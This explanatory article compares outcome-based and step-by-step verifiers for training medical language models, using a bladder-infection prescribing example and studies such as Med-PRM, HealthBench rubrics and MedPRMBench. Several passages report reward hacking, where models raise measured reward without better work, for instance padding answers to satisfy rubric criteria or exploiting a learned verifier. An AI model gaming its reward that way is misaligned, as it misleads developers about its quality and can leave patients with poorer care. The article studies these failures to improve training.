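# Rewarding sound clinical reasoning or correct answers: verifiers that check the reasoning of medical language models

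## Answer checks, reasoning checks and how they train a medical model

A medical language model is a program that reads text about a patient or a medical question and writes a reply, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a further question. Developers usually start with a general model trained on a huge body of text, then train it further for medical work. Much of this medical training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier is any program or model that checks an output and returns a judgement. Developers can also use one after training to pick the best of several answers or flag a doubtful one for a clinician.

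Many of these models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the answer. A model that talks with patients also leaves a record of what it asked. Developers can therefore reward a correct answer however the model reached it, reward the way the model reached it, or reward both. Researchers disagree about which choice produces a model that patients can safely rely on.

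### One patient, four responses

A 30-year-old woman writes to an online clinic that it burns when she urinates, and she asks for an antibiotic. A likely cause is a bladder infection, also called a lower urinary tract infection. For women who are not pregnant, NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England's health service, lists a three-day course of nitrofurantoin among the first choices if their eGFR (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) is at least 45 ml/minute. This woman is not pregnant and has healthy kidneys, no drug allergies and no fever, but her message doesn't mention any of this.

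Response A asks about pregnancy, allergy, fever and kidney disease, gets reassuring replies, and prescribes nitrofurantoin. Response B prescribes nitrofurantoin at the same dose without asking anything. Response C asks the same four questions as A and then prescribes amoxicillin, which NICE lists for this infection only in pregnancy and childhood, and only if a urine culture has shown that the drug will work. Response D prescribes amoxicillin without asking anything.

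Each of the four questions can change the prescription. In pregnancy, NICE recommends seven days of treatment instead of three and a urine sample before the first dose, and it advises against nitrofurantoin at term because the drug may destroy the newborn's red blood cells. Fever suggests that the infection has spread to the kidneys, which NICE covers in a separate guideline; its *Summary of the evidence* lists kidney failure, septicaemia and preterm labour among the possible complications. Pharmacists in England who supply nitrofurantoin without a doctor's prescription follow a written direction, NHS England's *Supply of nitrofurantoin capsules/tablets for the treatment of Urinary Tract Infection* (2023), which excludes patients with a known eGFR below 45 or a known hypersensitivity to the drug. Allergies also affect the choice of substitute, since pivmecillinam, one of NICE's second choices,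 is a penicillin.

### From a score to a change in the model

Suppose the clinic's developers train a model on this woman's message. They give the message, called the prompt, to the current model several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write or do next. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for turning the scores of such a group of rollouts into an update to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO and used 64 rollouts per question. This example uses four, responses A to D.

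The verifier now scores each rollout. An outcome check is a judgement of the final answer or action only, so let it return 1 for a suitable drug and 0 for an unsuitable one. A and B get 1, C and D get 0. GRPO then works out each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and C and D have −1. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in A and B and lowers it for every token in C and D. To keep the update small, GRPO stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio, and adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The developers repeat this over many prompts. Older methods needed a second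 model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a typical attempt would be. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

A process check is a judgement of the steps that led to the answer. Let one return 1 if the model asked all four questions before it prescribed, and 0 otherwise. The same arithmetic gives a different update:

| Response | Asks first? | Drug | Outcome reward | Advantage from outcome reward | Process reward | Advantage from process reward |
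|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | nitrofurantoin | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | no | nitrofurantoin | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | yes | amoxicillin | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D | no | amoxicillin | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The outcome check gives A and B the same score, so training reinforces careful and blind prescribing equally. The process check scores A above B, but it also reinforces C, which prescribes the wrong drug. Simply adding the two rewards would rank A first and leave B and C tied, so a developer who wants both correct answers and sound reasoning has to consider how to weight them.

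The advantage is relative to the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, so it is zero when all of them get the same reward. If all four rollouts prescribe nitrofurantoin without asking a question, an outcome check gives each a reward of 1 and a process check gives each 0. Neither check trains the model to start asking, because reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that appears in at least one rollout.

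The credit is also coarse, because every token in A receives the same +1, whether it belongs to the question about pregnancy or to a pleasantry. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because a reward at the end of the dialogue does not identify which question changed the decision and which wasted time.

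*DeepSeekMath* includes a finer version of GRPO, in which a process reward model, trained to score each reasoning step for correctness, gives a reward at the end of every step. GRPO normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. If a rollout has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second get −1.0, and those in the third get −1.5. The bad third step rightly gets the largest penalty, but the sound first step is penalised too.

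### Why response B is dangerous

B's prescription is based only on the opening message, so a woman who types the same sentence gets the same drug even if she is 39 weeks pregnant or has a fever and an infection that has reached her kidneys. Murphy and Saenz make the general point that two agents can choose the same action and differ greatly in reliability, because one gathered the findings that support it and the other guessed.

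An outcome check does detect this eventually, if the training cases include the other patients. If 100 women send the identical message and five of them have a condition that rules out the usual prescription, a policy that always behaves like B scores 95 out of 100. A policy that always behaves like A, and acts properly on the replies, scores 100, so outcome rewards favour asking by five points.

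That margin is small, and questions are usually penalized. Murphy and Saenz deduct reward from their simulated agents for each question, which is sensible because an agent that asks everything causes delay and burden. With a deduction of 0.01 per question in the imaginary clinic, A averages 0.96 against B's 0.95. With a deduction of 0.05, A falls to 0.80, so training now favours the model that never asks. In the original group of four, the larger deduction gives B an advantage of about 1.18 and A only 0.78. These numbers are invented, and a developer could penalize harm to a pregnant patient by far more than one point. But someone has to choose that penalty and put enough pregnant patients into the training set.

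"Outcome" also has a narrower meaning here than a doctor might expect. The verifier compares the prescription with a reference answer, and nobody waits to learn whether the woman got better. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object to this in *Position*. They reviewed the training data of general-purpose medical models and found that the language models learn about treatment from publications, guidelines and question banks. Only some smaller models, which work on sequences of events in health records and not on language, trained on real treatments paired with what happened to the patients afterwards. The usual outcome check measures agreement with human opinion about the right answer, so any errors in that opinion carry over to the check.

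### What a process check can examine

A process check can assess the written steps, the claims within them, or what the model did during the consultation. People often call all three "reasoning", but a response can pass a check of one and fail a check of another.

A check on written steps judges whether each step in the reasoning trace is sound. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such verifier, Med-TIV, which searches external medical knowledge bases while it decides whether a trace contains errors. A check on assertions splits a longer text into single checkable statements and looks for evidence for each. *VeriFact* (2025) does this for clinical documents such as discharge summaries, comparing each claim with the patient's electronic health record. A check on actions uses the log of the agent's actions, not its prose.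 Murphy and Saenz's simulators record which findings the agent requested, when it stopped and what it then did, and compare that sequence with the best possible one, which they can compute exactly.

Suppose response B comes with a trace in which the model concludes that nitrofurantoin is suitable because the patient is not pregnant and has no allergies. A verifier that judges only whether each step follows from the last might pass this trace, since the conclusion seems to follow from the premises. An assertion check against a pharmacology reference might also pass the claim about the drug. An assertion check against the conversation would fail the claim about pregnancy, because the woman never mentioned it. An action check would also fail B, because the log contains no questions.

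A trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the model's answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, say that a good score on their rubric is a judgement about the response and no direct evidence of the internal process behind it. The log has the further advantage of recording questions that the model really asked. It does not record whether the model used the replies, and in response C it may not have.

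Verifiers also differ in how they judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates learned checks, in which a trained model predicts whether a step is right, from programmatic checks, in which code tests a stated condition. Checking whether the model asked about allergies before it prescribed can be close to programmatic. Judging whether an inference is clinically reasonable needs a trained model or a clinician, and a trained model makes mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

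### The comparison in mathematics

The argument over the two kinds of feedback took its present form in mathematics, where final answers are easy to mark. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared the two on grade-school word problems using a 70-billion-parameter model. Some models learned from final answers alone. Others imitated worked solutions written by people or trained against human judgements of each step. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct final answer came with at least one faulty step (the trace error).

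The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers, with 23.5% wrong for the model that trained on answers and 22.3% for the model that imitated full solutions. Trace error differed more, at 12.4% for the best model that had learned from answers alone and 3.8% for a model that trained with step-by-step feedback. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled six, and got the correct 12. The trace figures are noisy because human raters marked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both raters had to find a fault, or as high as 22.8% if one was enough.

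Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77%). They guessed that recognising a bad step is easier than solving the problem. When they trained a policy against this reward model instead of the answer check alone, trace error fell to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a similar effect with a method that rewards a verifier only for judging outcomes correctly but also improves its step checking.

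Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human labour. Labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions. The resulting process reward model chose among many candidate solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two reward models had trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on identical data, and step-level feedback did better there too. They attributed the advantage to credit assignment, because a step label shows where a solution went wrong. They explained the near-tie in the earlier DeepMind work by arguing that the two kinds of feedback perform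 about equally when there are few step labels.

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to make it set out its work step by step, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve it. They tested how well a verifier selects among the model's answers, so their result does not show what happens when a model is trained for weeks to score well with that verifier. They also wrote that it was unknown how far the finding would apply beyond mathematics.

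### What changes in medicine

Uesato and colleagues argued that rewarding correct answers in mathematics also tends to improve the reasoning steps, because a wrong step usually ruins the answer. They expected a weaker effect in other fields. Response B gets the drug right but skips every step, so rewarding its answer would do nothing to improve its reasoning. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy while experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 63 of every 95 correct diagnoses had a faulty step in their reasoning.

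Medical reasoning steps are also seldom provable. An algebra step such as "So 5x = 6x − 14" is either right or wrong, but "No fever, so the kidneys are probably clear" is a sensible inference that will sometimes fail. Jiang and colleagues therefore judge whether a step is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, not whether it follows by strict logic. Two good doctors may judge the same step differently.

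The clinical standards that a verifier checks against change over time. NHS England's direction on nitrofurantoin went through three versions in a year. The July 2023 version removed two drugs from the list of interactions, and the January 2024 version added abnormal vaginal discharge, suspected sexually transmitted infection and urethritis to the reasons for not supplying it. Before the January change, a pharmacist could leave out the question about discharge without breaking a rule. A verifier trained on labels from 2023 would keep approving consultations that left it out until somebody retrained it.

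Several routes can be right. NICE lists trimethoprim beside nitrofurantoin as a first choice where the risk of resistance is low, and NHS Pharmacy First Scotland's *UTI PGD assessment form* (2025) gives trimethoprim as the first choice in most Scottish health boards. NICE sets a kidney-function threshold for nitrofurantoin. Under the Scottish form, a recent kidney result is ideal, but a patient with no history of kidney problems can have nitrofurantoin without one. NHS England accepts allergy information from the patient or from the national care record, so a model that reads the record without asking the patient has still checked. Jiang and colleagues want valid alternative routes to earn credit. A verifier that uses a single reference solution, as is possible when marking mathematics, would reject valid decisions such as those of a Scottish pharmacist following local rules.

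## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Many developers avoid having to choose among valid routes by scoring only the prescription and letting the model find its own way there.

### Why leave the steps unscored

Final answers are easy to check. *MedVLThinker* (2025), a recipe for training models on medical images and questions, gives each response +1 if its final choice is correct and in the expected format, and −1 otherwise. This requires only an answer key, which exam questions already have, so nobody has to write out or grade any reasoning.

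Reasoning steps are harder to grade than final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, a general reasoning model, and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces the decisions behind R1 and other research projects. It reports that the team struggled to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The team also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured reward while the quality of its work stays flat or falls. Developers then have to keep retraining the verifier.

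A step verifier also reflects somebody's idea of how to reason. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a single medical decision can have several valid justifications, so no one reasoning path can serve as the truth. They don't test this general claim about medicine, but it is plausible. For the woman with burning urination, one doctor might start from the most likely cause and look for reasons to doubt it, while another might first rule out pregnancy and kidney infection, and both would prescribe nitrofurantoin. A verifier trained on the first doctor's notes might score the second doctor's reasoning lower, and GRPO would then train the model away from a good method. Liu and colleagues also object that nobody can guarantee the validity of the worked reasoning that many developers copy from commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, because checking every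 trace by hand costs too much.

Most importantly, the woman needs the right drug, and good reasoning doesn't help her if it ends in the wrong one. On this view, response B is dangerous because its prescription would harm some patients, and training on enough of those cases should correct it. Developers would then need to collect such cases instead of grading reasoning steps.

### Turning exam questions into checkable problems

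Medicine at first lacked mathematics' large supply of problems with one checkable answer. To make some, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from two collections of medical exams. They removed short questions, questions that three small language models all answered correctly, and questions that asked for the incorrect option or had several right answers. They then used GPT-4o to remove questions whose answer might be ambiguous. GPT-4o rewrote the remaining questions without their options, because a model can often guess the answer from a short list. This left 40,000 "verifiable medical problems".

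One question describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and an enlarged heart, and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia. A model might write "long-standing atrial fibrillation", which is a form of the same condition, so the verifier has to understand medical names. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o for this, giving it the model's final answer and the reference and having it return true or false. In a hand check of 200 verdicts, it was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for simple text matching.

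In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each problem. If the verifier rejected the answer, GPT-4o tried again by taking a new approach, going back to an earlier one, or checking or correcting its latest attempt. The researchers rewrote each successful series of attempts as one continuous trace and fine-tuned their own models on about 20,000 of these traces. The second stage was reinforcement learning. A response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if it did not think before answering, and the content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

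The version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) averaged 55.4% on a set of medical tests at the start, 59.8% after the first stage, and 63.9% after the second. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points when the model wrote long traces and only 1.1 when it answered directly, so the unscored reasoning seems to have helped. But the model had learned to imitate traces from GPT-4o, so the experiment could not show that rewarding answers alone was enough.

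Later work dropped the example reasoning. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice answers alone. It did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on familiar kinds of question and about 8 percentage points better on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed on 19,178 questions, with a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, starting from the same models as HuatuoGPT-o1. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 58.7% to 76.2% on US licensing-exam questions, against 72.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1. On MedXpertQA, a much harder exam set, their 70-billion-parameter model rose from 21.3% to 32.6%, against 26.4% for HuatuoGPT-o1.

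AlphaMed also wrote its reasoning in numbered steps, although the reward did not require this. Liu and colleagues call this emergent, but the starting model could already reason step by step on request, so training may only have strengthened an existing tendency. Researchers also disagree about whether rewarding only the final answer leads to good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it encourages good reasoning, while *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that it does not guarantee it.

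The method has changed little since. *Lingshu* (2025), a model for medical images and text, used 100,000 examples and limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of them. *InfiMed2* (2026), another such model, uses a reward in which the accuracy of the answer counts nine times as much as its format.

### Rubrics for answers that no key can mark

Most patient questions have no answer key. A rubric instead lists criteria for a good response, each with a number of points, and a language model judges which ones the response meets. The best-known set is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes as containing 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. Criteria for undesirable content have negative points. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points.

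An invented rubric for the woman's consultation shows what this does to the four responses:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a first-choice drug | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about pregnancy | +6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks about allergies | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Prescribes a drug that is unsuitable for her | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Score (points ÷ 20) | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

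Supporters of outcome rewards can treat this as a natural extension of their method, because the judge grades the whole response and nobody labels each reasoning step. But the two criteria about asking questions are process checks, and they are the only reason A beats B. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a similar check in HealthBench, where one of the five scoring categories, context awareness, includes whether the model asks clarifying questions when it needs to. Baichuan-M2's rubrics score "consultation logic" and "inquiry logic" alongside diagnostic accuracy. Over the whole consultation, a question is a step towards the prescription, although one could call it the outcome when it is the best reply, because HealthBench grades only the last message in a conversation.

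The invented rubric still gives B, which prescribes blindly, a GRPO advantage of about +0.39, compared with +1.36 for A, which asks first. Training would keep reinforcing B's behavior, though less than A's.

Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan, used rubrics on a large scale. Its developers trained it first on questions with definite answers, then on open questions with rubrics, then on conversations with a simulated patient. Clinicians chose and weighted the first criteria, and a model learned to write more for each new case. When another model compared 100 of these generated rubrics with expert ones, agreement was 92.7%, though criteria only had to address the same dimension to count as agreeing. Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. At the time, only OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher, at 46.2.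 A year later, *ConRub-Med* (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from about 6 to 39.0.

A model can often raise these scores by adding material, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as checks that something is present. Baichuan's developers saw their model try to cover everything, and they added a small bonus for brevity that applies only when a response already scores well. Averages can also hide worse performance on some cases. The developers of *Cura 1T* (2026), a healthcare model, trained it on the points it had been leaving out, and its HealthBench Hard score rose from 0.222 to 0.332. But it did 0.508 worse than the original model on one subset of cases, so they undid that round of training.

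By 2026 Baichuan had stopped relying on rubrics alone. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) added a separate check of medical facts, because the earlier reward had pushed the model towards rare details that were more likely to be false. It also rewards each stage of a consultation separately, to ease the credit assignment problem. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, May 2026) compared 61 models and ranked Baichuan-M3 third on open-ended medical tasks and eighth on tasks with checkable answers. That is a strong result for a specialised model, but it can't be credited to outcome checks because the model was trained with a mixture of rewards.

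### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

Rubrics replace the answer key with a judge that makes mistakes. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much those mistakes matter. They screened 52 language models as judges of HealthBench criteria and picked 12 to use in training. With these judges, they trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt.

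The researchers measured each verifier's error by comparing its verdicts with those of three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, so "error" here means disagreement with other language models. They used F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the verifier marks a criterion as met and the reference model doesn't, or the reverse. The same three models then graded the trained models on different HealthBench tasks. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but in a separate comparison the three reference models all agreed on only 81.5% of criteria.

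The table gives results on the hard tasks for six of the 12 verifiers:

| Training verifier | F1 | Score, 8B model | Score, 4B model | Score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
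| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the reference models more often than the larger Gemma model did, but it trained the 8B model equally well. Grading 1,000 tasks with it costs about $0.45, compared with $133 for Opus. Nobody trained a model with Opus as the verifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether Opus would have produced a better model.

Two verifiers harmed the models they were used to train. With LFM2 24B, which agreed with the reference models about half the time, the smallest model's average response shrank from 808 tokens early in training to about one token by step 49. Qwen3 8B left all three models worse than they started, although its F1 matched that of Gemma 4 26B. Plesner and colleagues could not explain this.

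The title is also more favorable to cheap verifiers than some of the results are. On a mixture of hard and ordinary tasks, 11 of the 12 verifiers improved the 8B model. Only three of the eight completed runs improved the 4B model, and only three of 11 improved the 1.7B model. The two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash were the successful verifiers for both smaller models.

GRPO helps explain why training can work with a flawed verifier. If the verifier wrongly credits all eight rollouts with meeting the same criterion, every reward rises equally and no advantage changes. Random mistakes also tend to average out over thousands of prompts, but mistakes that always favour the same behaviour do not. F1 counts all these mistakes alike, which may be why it predicts the results of training so poorly.

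The finding that training tolerates some errors by cheap verifiers gives outcome checks less support than it seems to, because HealthBench's criteria also include process checks, such as whether a model asked for information. Training tolerated some errors on those checks too. Anyone who rejects step verifiers because they make mistakes therefore has to show that those mistakes are more damaging than a rubric judge's. The study covered only small models from one family and did not test whether a model can learn to exploit a particular verifier.

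### Ambiguous questions and lucky answers

Supporters accept that an answer key works only where there is one answer. The woman's infection has two first-choice drugs, so the filters that Chen and colleagues used would probably remove a question asking which one to give her. Models trained on the remaining questions practise on parts of medicine with settled answers. Liu and colleagues say that their closed questions may not capture real clinical reasoning, and that open questions are subjective and often need human graders.

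Rewarding only the final answer also means accepting that a model can be right by luck. Suppose it knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses in each of eight rollouts. The chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and each lucky rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73. On a question the model answers correctly in six of eight rollouts, each correct rollout gets only about +0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces correct answers most strongly on questions the model usually gets wrong, where a correct answer is most likely to be luck.

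The usual defence is that training favours sound reasoning over many questions, because bad reasoning that reaches the right option one time in four is penalized the other three times. This works for guesses, but a shortcut that is usually right will usually be rewarded, as response B is when 95 of 100 patients can safely take the usual drug. Multiple-choice tests also allow other shortcuts. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options affects how models answer, especially smaller ones.

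Liu and colleagues trained a model only on questions that the starting model had already answered correctly five times out of five, and the trained model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA, one of the hardest medical exam sets. They took this as a warning that high scores on such tests may not reflect genuine reasoning.

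## The case for trained verifiers that judge each reasoning step

Supporters of step verifiers want to score every step of the reasoning trace, both to catch lucky answers and to find where a bad response went wrong. Suppose a model works through the woman's case in six steps and wrongly states in the fourth that nitrofurantoin is safe right up to delivery. The drug is still right for her, so an outcome check returns 1. A step verifier with the relevant knowledge gives the fourth step a low score, which shows a reviewer where to look and gives a developer a reason to prefer another response.

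A verifier needs medical knowledge to judge each step, but what a language model remembers is incomplete and goes out of date. Developers therefore often supply retrieved documents, such as guidelines and textbook passages, so that the verifier can compare each step with a source. In principle, this also helps when standards change. If NICE revises its advice on nitrofurantoin, for example, the developer can replace a document instead of relabelling thousands of traces.

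### How Med-PRM works

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built a process reward model along these lines. They sampled 16 reasoning traces for each of 11,678 exam-style questions, most of them from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. They prompted the model to start every step with "Step" and a number, which made the traces easy to split, and dropped traces with fewer than three steps or more than nine. The numbering avoids DeepSeek's difficulty in defining a step, but it leaves the division to the model that writes the trace, so a single step may contain one inference or several.

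Next, a search model used the question and a trace together as a query to retrieve 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the clinical reference work StatPearls, and a set of texts on rare diseases. It then ranked all 400 and kept 32. The verifier received only the first 3,072 tokens of these documents, because the documents, question and trace together had to fit into 4,096 tokens.

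Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then marked each step of the trace 1 or 0, given the documents, the question and the correct answer. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20. The usual cheap method instead has a model continue the trace several times from each step, and labels the step by whether those continuations reach the right answer. Yun and colleagues object that on a hard question this marks down sound early steps because the model goes wrong later. In one of their examples, a trace about a patient with eye symptoms from Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, opens with two sound steps and later gives the wrong mechanism for the symptoms. The continuation method gave the opening steps low scores, while Gemini and the human experts passed them and failed the later ones.

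To test this more widely, two senior medical students and a physician labelled 180 steps from six questions. On the three hard questions, Gemini's labels correlated at 0.71 with the human ones (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two versions of the continuation method. The gap was much smaller on the three easy questions, where the correlation was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.64 and 0.70 for the continuation method. Six questions is a small sample, but the pattern fits the objection, since the continuation method should fail most where models seldom reach the right answer.

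Yun and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. It reads the documents, the question and the trace, but not the correct answer. After each step it predicts a plus or a minus, and the probability of the plus is the step's score.

Finally, the verifier helps choose among 64 answers to the same question. A trace gets the score of its weakest step. Best-of-N takes the answer from the highest-scoring trace, while a weighted vote adds up the scores of all the traces that reach each answer. For example, three of five traces about the woman might end in amoxicillin, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two in nitrofurantoin, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain majority vote picks amoxicillin by three to two, but the weighted vote picks nitrofurantoin by 1.7 to 0.7.

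Such a verifier should be judged by how much it adds to a plain majority vote, which needs no verifier. Meerkat, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 66.7% on MedQA with a single answer. A plain vote among 64 answers reached 76.0%, and the weighted vote reached 80.4%, so about two thirds of the total gain came from voting. Across four policies, Med-PRM added 3.4 to 4.3 points to plain voting on MedQA. Averaged over seven medical tests, it added 2.2 to 2.7 points for the three policies with full results. Those are useful gains for a verifier whose labels cost $20. On published hospital cases, where the model had to name the disease without options, Llama scored 49.2% with plain voting and 57.5% with best-of-N.

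Yun and colleagues also used the verifier to pick good traces and fine-tuned a new policy on them. With a single answer per question, the new policy averaged 62.9% on the seven tests, compared with 64.8% for the original model. It beat the original only when it could answer many times, scoring 73.5% against 72.7% after weighted voting. The evidence for Med-PRM, like that for the verifier Lightman and colleagues built for mathematics, is therefore mostly about choosing among answers, not about using step scores as a training reward.

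### Searching more than once

Med-PRM retrieves documents once, before it judges anything. If the fifth step depends on a fact that the original search didn't cover, the verifier has to rely on memory. It also returns only scores, so a doctor who disagrees with a low one can't see the reason for it. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* makes both criticisms. Its verifier, Med-TIV, writes some analysis, sends a search query, reads the results, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. On a trace about the woman, it could look up the usual dose of nitrofurantoin and then its risks in late pregnancy. The written analysis stays available as a critique.

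The researchers trained Med-TIV by reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The verifier judged each trace eight times, and each judgment in the required format got a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers trained only on traces where the eight judgments did not all get the same reward, since the verifier learns nothing from GRPO when the rewards are identical. They ran two rounds of training with 20,000 traces each.

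Med-TIV's verdict is on whether the whole trace contains an error. No reward depended on naming the right step or giving a good reason, so Med-TIV itself learned from an outcome check. It can reach the right verdict with a mistaken critique, much as response B reaches the right drug without asking anything. Its developers see the lack of step labels as a strength, because labels for whole traces are cheaper and less noisy. They took the labels from the Med-PRM dataset and describe them as human-annotated. But Yun and colleagues report human labels for only 180 steps, so most of the labels probably come from exam answer keys or Gemini.

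The paper reports relative accuracy gains of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA for a 7-billion-parameter model with Med-TIV's help. A 23.5% relative gain would take a model from 50% to about 62%, and a 32% gain on a hard exam would take one from 15% to about 20%. The baseline is the model working alone, so the gains include whatever plain voting would have added. A more informative result is that Med-TIV matched the accuracy of earlier reward models with one eighth as many sampled traces. However, each judgement takes more computation because it can involve several searches and a page of text.

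### Which mistakes a verifier catches

Exam scores show little about which kinds of error a verifier detects. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench* to test this by inserting known errors into sound reasoning. They took the questions from seven medical collections that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. Doctors had already written the reasoning for some of these questions. Strong language models wrote it for the rest, and the researchers kept only the traces that reached the right answer. To decide where to insert errors, they mapped which steps in each trace other steps depended on and which concerned safety.

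Eighty-six practising physicians in China checked the results. The test has 6,500 questions, each with a clean trace and a corrupted one, and 113,910 labelled steps in all. When pairs of physicians independently labelled the same 1,000 cases, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps, so even an ideal verifier would disagree with some doctors fairly often.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 6,870 other questions they had prepared in the same way. The table shows how many of the wrong steps it caught for each of the 14 error types.

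| Error in the step | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Gets a calculation, dose or unit wrong | 97.5% |
| Insists on one treatment when several are acceptable | 96.8% |
| Follows a distracting or false detail in the case | 95.5% |
| Adds a needless test or step | 94.6% |
| Argues in a circle | 91.5% |
| Invents a finding that the case doesn't contain | 86.4% |
| Confidently contradicts a fact in the case | 86.3% |
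| Leaves important diagnoses off the list of possibilities | 84.9% |
| Applies knowledge from the wrong kind of patient or setting | 81.0% |
| Gets the timing or sequence of events wrong | 73.6% |
| Contradicts an earlier step | 71.3% |
| Misses a serious danger, such as a drug contraindication | 68.8% |
| Goes against the best current evidence | 67.2% |
| Skips a prerequisite, such as checking for allergies | 53.4% |

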